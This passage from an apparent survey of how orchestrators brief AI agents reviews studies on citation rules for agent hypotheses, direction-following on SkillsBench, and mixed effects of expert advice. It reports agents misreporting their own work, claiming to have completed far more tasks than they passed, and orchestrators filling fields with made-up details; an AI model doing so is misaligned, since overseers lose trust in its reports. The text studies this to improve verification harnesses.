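An orchestrator can still fill a field in a fixed form with something it has made up. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, used a rule that might prevent this by requiring every hypothesis to cite a concrete earlier result or be labeled an extrapolation. Over ten weeks, their single agent ran about 100 experiments on the design of an image-recognition network. They introduced the rule after a first phase in which the agent mostly adjusted settings.

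| Measure | Before the rule | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that changed the code | 2 of 42 (5%) | 16 of 21 (76%) |
| Papers cited | 0 | At least 24 |
| Hypotheses that improved the network | 36% | 38% |

The agent clearly began to propose a different kind of experiment, but this can't be attributed to the rule alone, because at the same point the researchers also gave the agent access to scientific literature, permitted changes to the code, and encouraged new mechanisms. The agent's success rate hardly changed, although improvements were presumably harder to find by then. Safdar and Saadeldin also report that decisions got worse when they briefly removed the fixed template for recording each experiment, but they give no figures.

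The same kind of rule could suit an orchestrator's briefs. Every detail that the user didn't supply would need either a source or a label saying that it is a guess. Nobody seems to have tested this, although it would be cheap to try. Stojanovska and colleagues' 20 prompts about newer books, with four models and two delegation setups, would need only

20 × 4 × 2 = 160 runs

for one pass with the new rule.

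### Directions that agents miss

More complete briefs help only as far as agents follow them. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents follow directions on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks that come with written advice on how to do them. They used a language model to extract 509 directions from the material that agents could see, then checked which ones each agent carried out. Seven models followed between 79.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and 86.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol) of the directions.

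Agents in AM-Bench almost always respected the limits stated in a complete brief. The tests are too different for a strict comparison, but obeying a prohibition may be easier for agents than remembering every item on a to-do list.

The tasks have about six directions each. If GPT-5.6 Sol missed directions independently, it would meet all of them in about

0.864⁶ ≈ 42%

of tasks. It actually passed the official tests on 71%. Its misses probably cluster in the same tasks, and the tests may not check every direction.

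Agents were also poor judges of whether they had finished. GPT-5.6 Sol reported completing all 87 tasks but passed only 62. Across the seven models, the claimed completion rate was 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points higher than the pass rate.

Li and colleagues therefore built a harness that turns checkable directions into tests and prevents the agent from finishing until it passes the mandatory ones. The average pass rate rose from 61.1% to 73.1%, and all seven models improved. The harness also gives the agent feedback and lets it make repairs, so some of the gain may come from the extra work. It can't enforce vague or subjective directions, which remain only advice. Another advantage of a specific direction such as "return at most five claims" over "be thorough" is that a program can check it.

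An agent may also ignore a suggestion until it becomes a requirement. Safdar and Saadeldin's original brief listed possible research directions, but the agent did not try two of them. When they later required "bold" hypotheses and gave five examples, including those two, the agent tried versions of all five. Only two of the 18 experiments in that phase improved the network. Late in the phase, the agent repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different approach, then proposed another small variation.

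### Advice that narrows the search

Following advice closely can also make the result worse. In Buildrix, adding the engineer's advice to a structured request lowered the success rate from 79% to 68%. Most of the drop seems to come from mistakes and weak methods, although the software environment caused four of the 15 additional failures.

The clearest drop was in a project that required choosing a simplified model of a building's heat flow, where successes fell from 12 to 6 in 18 runs. The advice had encouraged more elaborate testing and more complicated models. In a project about a heat pump, 15 of 18 agents with the engineer's method followed it step by step and matched the engineer's score of 94.4. In eleven runs, at least eight of them without the advice, agents looked more closely at their models' errors, found a cold-weather operating mode that the engineer had missed, and scored 99.5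 or more.

The average effect is less certain than these cases suggest. Across 142 matched pairs of runs, the advice raised the score in 40, lowered it in 59 and left it unchanged in 43. If the advice had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, and more often if scores on the same project tend to change in the same direction. On one project, the advice raised the average score by 7 points.

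Other studies have also found mixed effects. Jiang and colleagues cite one study in which carefully prepared advice raised the pass rate on SkillsBench from 33.9% to 50.5% and another in which 92 of 98 sets of advice for software tasks had no significant effect.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that advice helps when it defines requirements and checks, and hurts when it prescribes a method. This explanation fits the heat-pump project, but they proposed it after seeing the results from only eight projects. An orchestrator could apply it by stating the requirements for the result and labeling any preferred method as optional, unless the user wants to test that method.
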